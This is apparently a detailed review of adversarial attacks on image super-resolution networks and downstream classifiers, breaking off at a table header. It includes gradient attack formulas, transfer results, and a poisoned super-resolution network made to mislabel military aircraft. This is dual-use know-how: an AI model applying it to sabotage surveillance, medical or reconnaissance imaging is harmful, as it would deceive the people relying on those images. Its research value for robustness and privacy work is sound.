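# Adversarial perturbation of low-resolution images against unknown super-resolution and classification models

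## The pipeline, the perturbation and what each side knows

Super-resolution enlarges a small digital image and fills in detail that the small image lacks. Since the mid-2010s, neural networks have done this much better than ordinary interpolation. People who run image-recognition systems often place such a network in front of a classifier, a second network that labels the picture with, for example, a kind of vehicle or a person's name. The two networks form a pipeline. A barely visible change to the small image can spoil the enlargement, mislead the classifier, or do both. Some researchers treat this as a danger to useful systems, others as a way to protect private photographs from face recognition. In either case, the person making the change can seldom inspect the networks that will process the image.

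### How a small image becomes a large one

The large original is the high-resolution (HR) image. Shrinking it gives the low-resolution (LR) image, which a super-resolution network enlarges into a super-resolved image. The scale factor (×2, ×4, ×8) is how many times wider and taller the super-resolved image is than the LR image.

Shrinking an image permanently destroys information. Suppose four HR pixels in a square average to one LR pixel of brightness 100. All four may have been 100, or two may have been 50 and two 150, arranged as a sharp vertical edge or a checkerboard. Many other combinations give the same average. At ×8, each LR pixel has to become 64 HR pixels. Dong, Loy and colleagues (2015), in *Image Super-Resolution Using Deep Convolutional Networks*, therefore call super-resolution ill-posed: it has no unique solution, and only prior knowledge of what pictures usually look like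 can narrow the choice.

Their network learns that knowledge from examples. It first enlarges the LR image with bicubic interpolation, a fixed smoothing formula, and then applies three layers of learned filters. The first layer extracts features from small patches, the second maps them to features of sharper patches, and the third assembles the output. In a typical configuration, each output pixel depends on 169 pixels of the interpolated image. During training, the network enlarges LR images whose HR originals the researchers have, and an optimiser adjusts the filters to reduce the mean squared difference between output and original, without considering what the picture shows.

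Mean squared error favours an average of the candidates, which tends to look soft. Later networks such as ESRGAN are trained for natural appearance instead. They produce sharper textures, but *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that they also amplify small perturbations more strongly.

### Why an operator enlarges before classifying

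Classifiers perform poorly on low-resolution images. In *Adversarial Images Against Super-Resolution Convolutional Neural Networks for Free*, Rajabi, Abbasi and colleagues (2022) cite top-5 accuracy (the true label is among the five best guesses) above 98% on the ImageNet photograph collection at 256×256 pixels, and below 65% at 16×16. In their own test, they sent 1,000 celebrity portraits of 16×16 pixels to the commercial recognition service Clarifai, which identified none. After a face-specific super-resolution network enlarged the same portraits ×8, to 128×128 pixels, Clarifai identified all of them.

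That network was trained on CelebA, the same collection of celebrity faces that the test portraits came from. On a different collection, FaceScrub, none of the networks that Rajabi and colleagues tried at ×8 produced faces that Clarifai could recognise. The jump from 0% to 100% therefore shows what an operator can gain with a well-matched network, not what any network can recover from any thumbnail. It still undermines the old assumption that a tiny picture is private. *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution* (Duba-Sullivan, Young and Reid, 2026) lists satellite and aerial reconnaissance, medical imaging and industrial inspection among the fields outside face recognition where super-resolution precedes automated analysis.

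Dong and colleagues gave the name "SRCNN" to their three-layer network, first published in 2014, and Choi and colleagues use it in that sense. Rajabi and colleagues use "SRCNN" for any convolutional super-resolution network. They tested four: CAR, RCAN (which has 815 convolutional layers by Choi and colleagues' count), SPSR and DeepFace. They did not test the 2014 network, so their findings about "SRCNNs" should not be read as findings about it.

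### The perturbation and its budget

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a model err while still looking valid to a human. The perturbation is the difference between this input and the clean one. Its budget, written ε or α, is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value.

The simplest recipe comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They call it the fast gradient sign method:

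x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true label and θ the weights of the classifier. J is the training loss, which rises as the classifier gives the true label less probability. The gradient ∇ₓJ contains one number per pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly. The method keeps only the signs of these numbers and uses them to move every pixel value up or down by the full budget. This takes one backward pass through the network.

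Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such tiny changes matter. The model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the products. If the weights have average magnitude m, a perturbation that moves each pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε·m·n. A 56×56 colour image has 9,408 pixel values, so ε = 0.03 (on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1) shifts the sum by about 282 times m. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. A 16×16 image has only 768 values, so the shift is about 23 times m, which suggests that very small images leave the perturber less room. This calculation assumes a linear classifier that reads the small image directly, and a super-resolution network in between can change the result.

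Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), stress that the method was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest perturbation that works. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), refine it by repeating it in small steps. Each step recomputes the gradient at the current image, changes pixels by one grey level out of 255, and clips any value that falls outside the budget. For a budget of eight levels, their rule prescribes ten steps. Iterating finds finer perturbations because the gradient at the starting image soon becomes unreliable as the image changes.

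Papers state perturbation budgets on different pixel scales, so the numbers can't be compared directly. Kurakin and colleagues count in grey levels, while Rajabi and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.03 is a little under eight grey levels. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) states a budget of 8/255, but its pixel values run from −1 to 1. If the budget applies on that scale, as the paper's update formula implies, it equals four grey levels, not eight.

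All these methods compute a new perturbation for each image, whereas a universal perturbation is a single pattern that works on most images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) builds one by going through a set of training pictures in turn. Whenever the current pattern fails to change a picture's label, the method adds the smallest extra change that does, then trims the pattern back to the budget. With 10,000 training pictures and a budget of ten grey levels, the pattern changed the label of 93.7% of unseen images on one classifier, VGG-F. Applying the pattern takes one addition per image.

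### Local models and transfer

When the perturber cannot inspect the target, they compute the gradient in the formula on their own network, the local model (many papers say "surrogate" or "source"). They hope that the perturbation transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Transfer between classifiers is common but uneven. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed patterns on six classifiers and tried each on the other five. Patterns from VGG-19 changed between 53.6% and 73.5% of the labels, and those from GoogLeNet changed between 39.2% and 46.2%.

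Such figures probably overstate how well a perturber who knows nothing would do, since all six classifiers were built for the same ImageNet task. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) criticises the usual evaluations for an assumption that brings in prior knowledge, and examines how training data and the number of classes affect the results. Rajabi and colleagues explicitly assume that the user's training pictures may overlap with the operator's, because the operator collects what users have shared. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), who reviewed hundreds of works for *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, found no standard framework for testing transfer and warn that assessments of different methods may be biased.

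### Measuring the result

The usual measure of how alike two images are is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(R² / MSE)

R is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two images. If every pixel is off by 8 out of 255, the MSE is 64, R² is 65,025, R²/MSE is about 1,016, and the PSNR is 30.1 dB. Halving the pixel error adds 6 dB. Choi and colleagues regard two images above 30 dB as visually identical. This is a rough rule because PSNR doesn't measure the pattern of the errors. Brightening a whole picture by eight levels gives the same PSNR as covering it with speckle of plus and minus eight.

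The gradient sign method moves nearly every pixel by the full budget ε, so ε almost determines the PSNR between the clean and perturbed images. The formula gives 30.5 dB for ε = 0.03, and Rajabi and colleagues measured 30.57 dB on LR images perturbed this way. Comparing the images after enlargement is more informative.

Two other measures are designed to match human judgement more closely. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness after adjusting for overall luminance and contrast, and identical images score 1. Learned perceptual similarity (LPIPS, or "PerSim" in Rajabi and colleagues) compares how a neural network's intermediate layers respond to the two images. Despite its name, it is a distance, so identical images score 0.

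The fooling rate, which measures success against the classifier, is the share of perturbed images that the classifier gets wrong. Rajabi and colleagues call this "transferability", even when the target classifier is the one on which they computed the perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count changed labels instead, which is equivalent only for images that the classifier got right before perturbation. A fooling rate should also be reported with the error rate on unperturbed images. Clarifai recognised 86.16% of unperturbed FaceScrub faces enlarged ×4 by one network, CAR, but only 33.05% of those enlarged by RCAN, so it failed on about two thirds of the RCAN images without any attack.

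Rajabi and colleagues define a perturbed image as having survivability if its super-resolved version fools the classifier and still looks like its true class to a person. They concede that privacy does not require the second condition. However, that condition distinguishes a perturbation that persists through super-resolution from one that only ruins the image.

### Sabotage and protection

Choi and colleagues consider surveillance, medical diagnosis and satellite photography, where the network does useful work and the attacker is whoever tampers with its input. Rajabi and colleagues reverse the roles. In their scenario, a person shares a small photograph, and a stranger enlarges and identifies it without permission. The stranger is the "adversary", and the owner, who adds the perturbation, is the defender. Choi and colleagues use "defence" to mean protecting the super-resolution network,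 while Rajabi and colleagues use it for the perturbation itself. The neutral terms are perturber, for whoever alters the LR image, and operator, for whoever runs the pipeline.

Protection does not have to involve a classifier. Huang and colleagues propose perturbing the low-resolution previews of picture agencies and streaming services, so that anyone who enlarges a preview to avoid paying gets a distorted image.

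Both uses rely on the same algorithms, but their requirements differ. An owner who still has the HR original can perturb it before shrinking it, and an ugly enlargement doesn't matter to the owner because only the operator sees it. A saboteur may have only the LR image, and if a doctor looks at the enlarged scan before anyone relies on it, visible damage would reveal the sabotage.

Some attacks on super-resolution do not change the LR image. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues train the network's weights so that warplanes in its output are labelled as tractor-trailers. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (2026) is the same group's later work on detecting such networks. *RefSR-Adv* (2026) alters the auxiliary reference picture that some networks take as a second input. Both attacks need access that someone who can only perturb LR images lacks.

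### What the perturber can inspect, and the routes open

"White-box" usually means that the perturber knows the target network's weights, and "black-box" means that they do not. With two networks in sequence, the terms are ambiguous unless the writer specifies which network they refer to. Rajabi and colleagues apply them only to the classifier, and the super-resolution network is unknown in both of their settings.

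| | Classifier known | Classifier unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Super-resolution network known** | The perturber can compute the effect of each LR pixel on the final label | The perturber can compute the damage to the enlargement, but not its effect on the label |
| **Super-resolution network unknown** | "White-box" in Rajabi and colleagues: exact gradients for the classifier, none for the enlargement | "Black-box" in Rajabi and colleagues: every gradient comes from a local model |

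Papers also disagree about queries. For Wiyatno and colleagues, a black-box attacker can observe the target's outputs. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) separates query-based attacks from transfer-based ones, which send the target no queries while computing the perturbation. Rajabi and colleagues count a classifier that the perturber has reconstructed through queries as white-box. Someone probing an online service can therefore count as a black-box or white-box attacker, depending on the paper. An owner posting a photograph is usually in the bottom right cell and cannot send queries, because the operator may not have built the pipeline yet.

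Three routes lead from these positions to a perturbed LR image.

One approach is to optimise through both networks. The perturber computes the classifier's loss on the super-resolved image and backpropagates it through the classifier and then the super-resolution network to the LR pixels. Yin and colleagues did this in 2018 against what Rajabi and colleagues describe as a known image-captioning system behind a known super-resolution network. The method optimises exactly the right quantity, but it requires access to both networks (the top left cell of the table). A perturber without that access could use local models in place of both. Rajabi and colleagues mention this idea and expect it to be expensive for ordinary users, but they do not try it.

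Another attack targets super-resolution alone. Choi and colleagues use the iterated sign method but replace the classifier's loss with ‖f(X) − f(X₀)‖₂, the distance between the enlargements of the perturbed image X and the clean image X₀. This attack needs no label or classifier, and it causes severe visible damage against known networks. It may not change the label, however, because classifiers tolerate a good deal of noise and can still recognise a face covered in artefacts.

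Rajabi and colleagues take the remaining route, ignoring the super-resolution network and attacking only a local classifier. In one version they perturb the HR image and then shrink it by averaging blocks of pixels. They reason that a network trained to restore the HR original should also restore the perturbation. In the other they train a small classifier on small images and perturb the LR image directly, though they acknowledge that they have no comparable explanation for this version. In both versions the perturber can change only the LR image. Rajabi and colleagues call this the real setting and compare it with an idealised one, in which the perturber could change the super-resolution network's output directly.

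There was some precedent for ignoring the processing between the perturbed image and the classifier. Kurakin and colleagues printed perturbed pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and classified the photographs. A large fraction of the pictures still fooled the classifier, even though they had made no allowance for the printer or camera. This result may not carry over to super-resolution, because a super-resolution network, unlike a camera, has learned what pictures usually look like.

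## Perturbing the image when the super-resolution network is known

Most published attacks that use a super-resolution network's weights aim only to degrade the upscaled image, not to influence the label a classifier gives it. *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023), a systematic review, found three papers on attacking super-resolution. All three assumed known weights and measured success by the distance between images, ignoring labels.

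### Pushing the enlargement away from its clean version

Choi and colleagues begin by enlarging the clean LR image X₀ and keeping the result, f(X₀), as a reference, so the perturber does not need the HR original. The attack then searches for a perturbed image X whose enlargement lies as far as possible from that reference:

L(X, X₀) = ‖f(X) − f(X₀)‖₂

To compute this distance, one squares the difference at every pixel value, adds up the squares and takes the root. Each of T rounds changes X in two steps:

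X̃ₙ₊₁ = clip₀,₁( Xₙ + (α/T) · sign(∇L(Xₙ, X₀)) )

Xₙ₊₁ = X₀ + clip₋α,α( X̃ₙ₊₁ − X₀ )

One forward and one backward pass through the super-resolution network yield the gradient ∇L, and the attack moves each LR pixel value by α/T in the direction of its gradient's sign. The first clip keeps each value between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the second keeps it within the budget α of its original value.

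Choi and colleagues use 50 rounds. With a budget of eight grey levels, each round moves a pixel value by 0.16 of a level, so 50 rounds can move it by at most eight. The second clip therefore has no effect, and a value reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign in every round. Few values can reach it, because the perturbed LR images are much closer to the originals than the budget allows. Moving every value by the full eight levels would give a PSNR of about 30 dB between the clean and perturbed inputs, whereas Choi and colleagues measured 41.37 dB for one network, EDSR.

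At the start of the attack, when X equals X₀, the two enlargements are identical, so the distance between them is zero and there is no usable gradient. The published equations do not address this problem. *RefSR-Adv*, which uses nearly the same loss, starts from a random perturbation within the budget. Malyshev, Molodetskikh and Vatolin (2026), in *Using Adversarial Attacks for Localized Generation of Super-Resolution Artifacts*, instead measure the distance from the HR original. That distance is not zero at the start, but computing it requires the original.

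### How much the networks amplify

Choi and colleagues tested perturbation budgets from 1 to 32 grey levels on eight ×4 super-resolution networks, using bicubic enlargement for comparison. They used three standard test sets, Set5, Set14 and BSD100, which contain 5, 14 and 100 images. On Set5, with a budget of eight levels, the PSNR between clean and perturbed images was 41.37 dB at EDSR's input and 17.05 dB at its output.

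Decibels hide how large that difference is. Turning the PSNR formula around gives the typical (root-mean-square) pixel error in grey levels:

error = 255 / 10^(PSNR/20)

The inputs differed by about 2.2 levels and the outputs by about 36, so EDSR amplified the perturbation roughly sixteenfold. A person would see no obvious change in the small image but would see fingerprint-like ripples across the large one. The output difference is measured against the enlargement of the clean image, which may itself misrepresent the scene, so it doesn't show how much accuracy was lost.

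The next table gives the results on BSD100 at the same budget. Each perturbation was computed on the network that then enlarged the image. The last column gives the results after the conversion above.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Convolutional layers | Trained with a GAN | Output PSNR (dB) | Typical error (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESRGAN | 16.7 | 351 | yes | 9.57 | 85 |
| RRDB | 16.7 | 351 | no | 14.59 | 48 |
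| 4PP-EUSR | 6.3 | 95 | yes | 15.02 | 45 |
| RCAN | 15.6 | 815 | no | 15.89 | 41 |
| EDSR | 43.1 | 69 | no | 16.14 | 40 |
| EDSR-baseline | 1.5 | 37 | no | 19.19 | 28 |
| CARN | 1.1 | 34 | no | 19.40 | 27 |
| CARN-M | 0.3 | 43 | no | 26.66 | 12 |

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a second network is trained to distinguish the first one's output from real photographs. "Adversarial" here does not refer to perturbations. ESRGAN and RRDB have the same structure and differ only in that ESRGAN uses GAN training, yet ESRGAN's error is nearly twice as large, which is the study's clearest evidence of the effect of GAN training. This training rewards crisp texture, so the network learns to create convincing detail from faint cues in the LR image, and a perturbation adds false cues of this kind.

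The evidence on size is more mixed. Choi and colleagues report that networks with more parameters or more layers tend to be more vulnerable. EDSR and its reduced version, EDSR-baseline, fit that pattern, with errors of 40 and 28 levels. The pattern does not hold among the large networks. EDSR has more than twice as many parameters as RRDB, and RCAN has more than twice as many layers, yet both have smaller errors than RRDB. The smallest network, CARN-M, has more layers than CARN but less than half its error. Because the eight networks differ in design, it is hard to separate the effect of size from the effects of other differences.

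Choi and colleagues propose a mechanism for the effect of depth. A convolutional filter combines each pixel with its neighbours, so each further layer can spread a disturbance slightly further. They tested this with what they call a partial attack, perturbing only the central quarter of the LR image and measuring the damage only outside it. The damage did spread, and the networks ranked in the same order as before. With ESRGAN, the untouched surroundings fell below 30 dB at every budget on all three collections, except at the one-level budget on Set5.

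The attack barely changed the output of bicubic enlargement, because each output pixel is a weighted sum of 16 nearby LR pixels, with fixed weights that add up to 1. Some weights are slightly negative, so the absolute values of all 16 add up to more than 1, about 1.5 at ×4 in a common version of the formula. A perturbation of eight levels therefore cannot move any output value by more than about 12 levels. A trained network has no such limit, but an operator who falls back on bicubic enlargement gives up the sharper picture that was the reason for using a network.

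To check whether steep gradients explain these differences, Choi and colleagues computed a robustness index that does not depend on any particular attack. They adapted it from CLEVER, a similar measure for classifiers. The procedure makes 1,024 copies of an image, each with a different random perturbation of at most one grey level. For each copy, it computes the gradient of L and sums the absolute values of its entries. The largest sum is the index, and a higher index means greater vulnerability.

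The index sums absolute values because the attack's budget limits how far each pixel value can move. If every pixel value moves by a small amount ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, the loss rises by about ε times that sum. The index thus estimates the steepest increase in loss available near the image. It correlated strongly with the damage from the actual attack. ESRGAN had the highest index values, and EDSR-baseline and CARN, which had similar results in the table, also had similar index values. Within a single network, the index also identified the more vulnerable images. However, computing it takes more work than running the attack, since it requires 1,024 gradients per image instead of 50.

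### One pattern for many images, one region, one chosen result

The same loss can be adapted to other purposes with small changes. For a universal perturbation, Choi and colleagues average the loss over all the images in a collection and apply the sign update to a single shared pattern Δ. Because the pattern has a fixed size, they crop the centre of every image to match. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who attacked classifiers, had instead processed images one at a time. The averaged pattern did slightly less damage than perturbations made for individual images and changed the inputs slightly more. Even with changes limited to four grey levels, it produced marked artefacts in RCAN's output. The pattern computed on BSD100 also worked on images from Set14, which was not used to compute it.

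A perturber may also want to confine the damage. Malyshev and colleagues use two masks on the output, and maximise the error inside a chosen region while minimising it everywhere else:

δ′ = δ + α · sign(∇(L_inside − L_outside))

Choi and colleagues' partial attack confined the perturbation to one region and counted damage only outside it. Here the perturbation may go anywhere in the LR image, and only the location of the damage matters. Maximising the error inside the region without the second term left visible distortions elsewhere. Malyshev and colleagues attribute these to the network's use of context from the whole picture. With the term added, small differences remained outside the region, but they no longer looked like broken texture. Five rounds of one grey level each were enough.

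They made 2,101 examples of faulty enlargement, each with the faulty area marked, to train and test programs that detect artefacts. The technique would work equally well for sabotage, because a flaw limited to one object looks much more like a natural error than ripples across the whole frame do.

The most worrying variant turns the enlargement into a different picture. Choi and colleagues reverse the sign of the update and replace the reference with a target image, so that each round brings the output closer to the target. In one demonstration, they took two neighbouring frames from a video of a man, the first with his eyes open and the second with them half closed. They perturbed the first frame so that its enlargement by 4PP-EUSR resembled the second. Ten of 20 observers judged the eyes in the result to be closed. In the other demonstration, a score card showed 87. After the attack, all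 20 observers read the number in the ESRGAN enlargement as 89.

Both demonstrations used a budget of 16 grey levels, twice that of the main experiments, and in both the target differed from the original only in a detail. Two chosen examples cannot establish how often the method works or how much the target can differ from the original. They do show that the output can look normal but have false content, and that the attack doesn't need a classifier, because a person reading the enlarged score card gets the wrong number.

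### Networks that enlarge to any size

The networks described so far each have one fixed scale factor. A newer family, based on a design called LIIF, can enlarge by any factor. An encoder turns the LR image into a grid of features. A small second network then takes these features and the coordinates of a point and returns the colour at that point. This second network is queried once for each output pixel, so enlarging a 100×100 image at ×30 takes nine million queries.

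This makes Choi and colleagues' loss demanding to compute, because every round compares two complete enlargements. Huang and colleagues describe the growth in computation as exponential, but by their own count of queries it is quadratic. It still exhausted the memory of a 48 GB graphics card at the larger scales. The perturber also may not know which scale the operator will choose.

Huang and colleagues solve both problems by sampling. They divide the picture into as many blocks as the LR image has pixels, pick four random points in each block, and measure how far the perturbation changes the colours at only those points. The 100×100 image needs 40,000 queries, whatever the scale. Sampling works because the colours of neighbouring points depend on the same features, so a perturbation that changes the colour at one point changes it at many others. In one test with just six blocks per picture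 and one point in each, the attack still brought the ×4 output below 27 dB. A second term in their loss exaggerates differences between neighbouring points and is meant to help the perturbation transfer to other networks.

Huang and colleagues also changed how far each value moves per round, from the constant α/T used by Choi and colleagues to ε in round one, ε/2 in round two, ε/3 in round three and so on. The first step reaches the limit of the perturbation budget, and later steps make smaller and smaller corrections. On LIIF at ×8, this brought the output down to 17.07 dB, compared with 22.87 dB with equal steps. The schedule needs no extra computation, and the difference suggests that equal steps leave much of the budget unused.

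The damage hardly depended on the scale. On BSD100, the PSNR between LIIF's clean and perturbed outputs was 17.85 dB at ×2, 16.62 dB at ×4, 17.07 dB at ×8 and 17.75 dB at ×30. Even at ×1.01, where the picture gains about one pixel in each direction, it was 27.10 dB. Evidently the harm comes mostly from passing the image through the network, and little comes from the amount of enlargement. Choi and colleagues' full comparison remained slightly stronger where it fitted into memory, with 16.37 dB at ×4. Sampling is about a quarter of a decibel weaker there, but its memory use is fixed.

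The PSNR between clean and perturbed inputs can be used to check which pixel scale the budget of 8/255 refers to. If the budget means four grey levels, as the update formula for LIIF implies, this PSNR cannot fall below 36.1 dB. It is about 38 dB for LIIF and a related network, LTE, which is consistent with that limit. For a third network, CiaoSR, it is about 32.5 dB, which is impossible under a four-level budget. Either the CiaoSR images received nearly twice the perturbation or their PSNR was computed on another scale. Because of this discrepancy, CiaoSR's much worse output at ×4 (12.35 dB) does not show that it is a weaker network than LIIF.

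The attack also works with smaller budgets. A nominal budget of 2/255, which is one grey level on this reading, lowered LIIF's ×4 output to 27.14 dB, a typical error of 11 levels. The tests at 1/255 used half a level on the same reading. Saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file could erase a change that small, because the file stores only whole levels.

Huang and colleagues also asked 60 people to compare pictures. When shown a clean and a perturbed LR image, participants could not decide which was better in 44% of cases, and in the rest they chose the perturbed image slightly more often. When shown the enlargements, they preferred the clean one in 84% of cases. The perturbation was therefore hard to see at low resolution, but the damage was obvious after enlargement. The method does not apply to fixed-scale networks, such as those that Choi and colleagues attacked, because its loss depends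 on querying a network at chosen coordinates.

### Transformers, Mamba and diffusion

All eight of Choi and colleagues' networks are convolutional. Many newer networks are transformers, which weigh information from distant parts of a picture, and some classification researchers had argued that transformers resist perturbations better. Grabinski (2023), in *On the unreasonable vulnerability of transformers for image restoration*, tested that idea on Restormer and two simplified relatives, all trained to remove blur from photographs. All three were highly susceptible to iterated gradient attacks. Deblurring keeps the size of the picture, so this is indirect evidence about super-resolution. Malyshev and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they produced artefacts on demand in DRCT, a super-resolution transformer.

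*RefSR-Adv* compares a wider range of designs, but it perturbs the auxiliary reference picture instead of the LR image. The four networks it tests borrow texture from this reference, a sharp photograph of a similar scene. One is convolutional (MASA), two are transformers (TTSR and DATSR), and one (SSMTF) uses Mamba, a design that processes the picture as a long sequence. The attack ran for 50 rounds with a perturbation limit of eight grey levels. The study reports PSNR against the true HR image, so the drop in PSNR measures the attack's effect.

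| Network | Clean reference (dB) | Drop with random noise (dB) | Drop with the attack (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTSR | 25.40 | 0.01 | 3.56 |
| MASA | 24.65 | 0.18 | 4.96 |
| SSMTF | 28.13 | 0.20 | 9.25 |
| DATSR | 27.76 | 0.14 | 10.64 |

Gaussian noise at the same nominal strength lowered the networks' output quality by at most 0.2 dB (random-noise column), so a general sensitivity to disturbance does not explain the results in this section. The damage comes almost entirely from the direction of the perturbation, which the perturber finds through the gradient, rather than from its size. Choi and colleagues reported no such control for LR images.

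How a network handled the reference picture mattered more than whether it was a transformer. TTSR and MASA shrink the reference before matching it, which blurs away much of a fine-grained perturbation. DATSR and SSMTF work at full resolution to recover more detail, so they also take in more of the perturbation. The earlier finding about training objectives mostly held for these networks too. Three of the four lost more when trained with a GAN and a loss for natural appearance than when trained for pixel accuracy alone, and SSMTF was the exception by a small margin. The attack was more effective when the reference closely resembled the LR image, because the networks then borrowed more from it.

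Diffusion networks, which *RefSR-Adv* sets aside, may behave differently. They start from random noise and remove it in stages, guided by the LR image. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that earlier networks modify the LR pixels directly and so carry a perturbation into the output, while a diffusion network's output is more isolated from those pixels. The paper uses this argument to support a defence for classifiers, and the argument concerns perturbations that were not designed against the diffusion network itself. A perturber who knew the weights could still compute gradients through the denoising stages. This would take a long time, and because each run starts from different noise, the perturber would have to average over many runs to find a perturbation that works on the next one. How much protection this gives is an open question.

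### From a spoiled picture to a wrong label

A degraded super-resolution output may or may not mislead a classifier. Huang and colleagues measured the effect on three recognition models that their attack did not take into account. The figures are recognition or detection accuracy.

| Task | LR image | Clean enlargement | Perturbed enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in photographs | 42.5% | 43.4% | 26.4% |
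| Detecting faces | 56.27% | 77.00% | 19.99% |
| Reading house numbers | 54.25% | 55.15% | 25.02% |

The attack reduced performance on every task, and the operator would have done better each time by skipping the enlargement. But the program could still read about three fifths of the text it had read in clean enlargements. On the hardest third of the text collection, accuracy fell only from 29.3% to 26.2%, perhaps because little of that text was legible to begin with. Face detection dropped most, but the test didn't cover identifying whose face it was. Ruining the enlargement therefore gives an image's owner some protection against recognition, but no guarantee for any particular picture.

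A perturber who also knows the classifier can aim at the label itself. Write Z = f(X) for the enlargement and, as before, J for the classifier's loss. The chain rule gives the gradient for the LR pixels:

∇_X J = (∂f/∂X)ᵀ · ∇_Z J

The factor on the right comes from the classifier and measures how each enlarged pixel affects the loss. The factor on the left comes from the super-resolution network and measures how each LR pixel affects each enlarged pixel. For a 16×16 colour image enlarged ×8, the backward pass turns 49,152 gradient values from the classifier into 768 for the LR image. The perturber can use these in the same iterated sign update as before.

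A small example shows why the perturber needs both factors. Suppose that raising one LR value by a level raises one enlarged pixel by three levels and lowers another by one, and that the classifier's loss rises by 0.1 per level added to the first pixel and 0.5 per level added to the second. Raising the LR value then changes the loss by 3 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.5 = −0.2, so the perturber should lower it. A perturber who knew only the classifier, and assumed that enlargement copies the LR value into both pixels, would compute 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 and raise the value, which would reduce the loss. With only the super-resolution network, the perturber would have no reason to choose either direction, because both change the enlarged image equally.

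Yin and colleagues targeted the later task in this way in *When Deep Fool Meets Deep Prior* (2018), a year before Choi and colleagues' study. They treated the search for a perturbation as an optimisation problem for a given super-resolution network and designed three attacks, each on a different task that follows the enlargement: classification, automatic captioning and style transfer, which repaints one picture in the manner of another. These tasks illustrate that the approach can target any later stage for which the attacker can write down a loss and compute its gradient. Choi and colleagues objected that this work treats super-resolution as a preliminary to another task and does not examine the robustness of super-resolution itself, but this matters little when the target is the whole pipeline.

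Later work has mostly aimed to damage the image. *Can adversarial modifications undermine super-resolution algorithms?* (2025), a conference talk, proposed concentrating the perturbation on edges and textures using GradCAM, which highlights the regions a classifier relies on. Its preliminary results came from earlier attacks on classifiers, and the extension to super-resolution was still under way.

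Gradients are exact only for the pipeline used to compute them, and a pipeline contains more than the two networks. In Duba-Sullivan and colleagues' experiments, for example, a further step resizes every picture to 256×256 pixels before classification. The perturber has to include such steps in the calculation. In *Deploying Adversarial Attacks in Super-Resolution Models*, a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, Reid, Duba-Sullivan and colleagues (2025) warn that a different interpolation kernel, another rounding rule or some random preprocessing can greatly weaken an attack on the input. They add that many published examples have noticeable artefacts.

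In the 2025 report, the attacker leaves the image unchanged and alters the super-resolution network instead. The attacker adjusts the network's weights using gradients passed back through the classifier and the network, then publishes the altered network for others to download. The training loss rewards a wrong label for one class of image, correct labels for all other classes, and faithful enlargement of every image. The report describes training SwinIR, a transformer, to make a 43-class classifier mislabel military aircraft. The classifier recognised 82% of the aircraft in high-resolution images but 10% in the network's output. It recognised 36% when the output came from a later version of the network, chosen for the best image quality.

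None of three other methods both caused errors and stayed inconspicuous. Two of them tried to teach the network to add perturbations against the classifier by training it on HR images that already contained them. The 2026 study by Duba-Sullivan and colleagues extended the successful method to three networks and found that it worked best when the classifier had few classes. With five classes, SwinIR's output led the classifier to label 80% of the aircraft as tractor-trailers, with no loss of PSNR. With 20 classes, the figure was 26%, and the enlarged images had visible artefacts and distorted colours.

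## Carrying the perturbation to an unseen super-resolution network

Someone who wants to perturb images but cannot inspect the operator's super-resolution network has to craft the perturbation on a local model and rely on it transferring. Transfer between classifiers is easy to score because the target's label is either right or wrong, but a super-resolution network outputs an image, so the score has to measure how much that image has changed.

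### Scoring transfer between pictures

Choi and colleagues run their attack on one network, feed the resulting LR image X to a different network f, and compare that second network's outputs for the perturbed and the clean image:

score = PSNR( f(X), f(X₀) )

A low score means heavy damage, and therefore good transfer. The local model shapes X but has no other influence on the score.

There is no natural threshold for judging whether the perturbation has worked on the target. One candidate is 30 dB, the PSNR above which, as a rule of thumb, two images look alike. Another is the PSNR that random noise would produce. *Deep Image Destruction* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up study of 16 networks for five tasks, including super-resolution, deblurring and colourising, defines a vulnerability index as the PSNR between the inputs divided by the PSNR between the outputs. For uniform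 random noise the index was close to 1, meaning that the output deteriorated about as much as the input. Noise spread evenly between −8 and +8 grey levels has a typical size of 4.6 levels, which is a PSNR of about 35 dB. If a perturbation with the same budget leaves the target's output at 35 dB or higher, it has probably done no more damage than noise would.

The ratio is an awkward measure because decibels are already logarithms. A network that amplifies every error tenfold reduces 40 dB to 20 dB (an index of 2) and 50 dB to 30 dB (an index of 1.67), although it behaves the same way in both cases. Subtracting the two values avoids this problem, since a difference of 20 dB always means tenfold amplification.

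### Eight networks tried on one another

The table below shows Choi and colleagues' results on BSD100, in decibels, with a perturbation budget of eight grey levels. Each row is a local model, ordered from best to worst by its average over the other seven targets. Each column is a target, ordered from most to least fragile. Bold figures come from attacks on a known network.

| Local model | ESRGAN | 4PP-EUSR | RRDB | RCAN | EDSR | EDSR-baseline | CARN | CARN-M |
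|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
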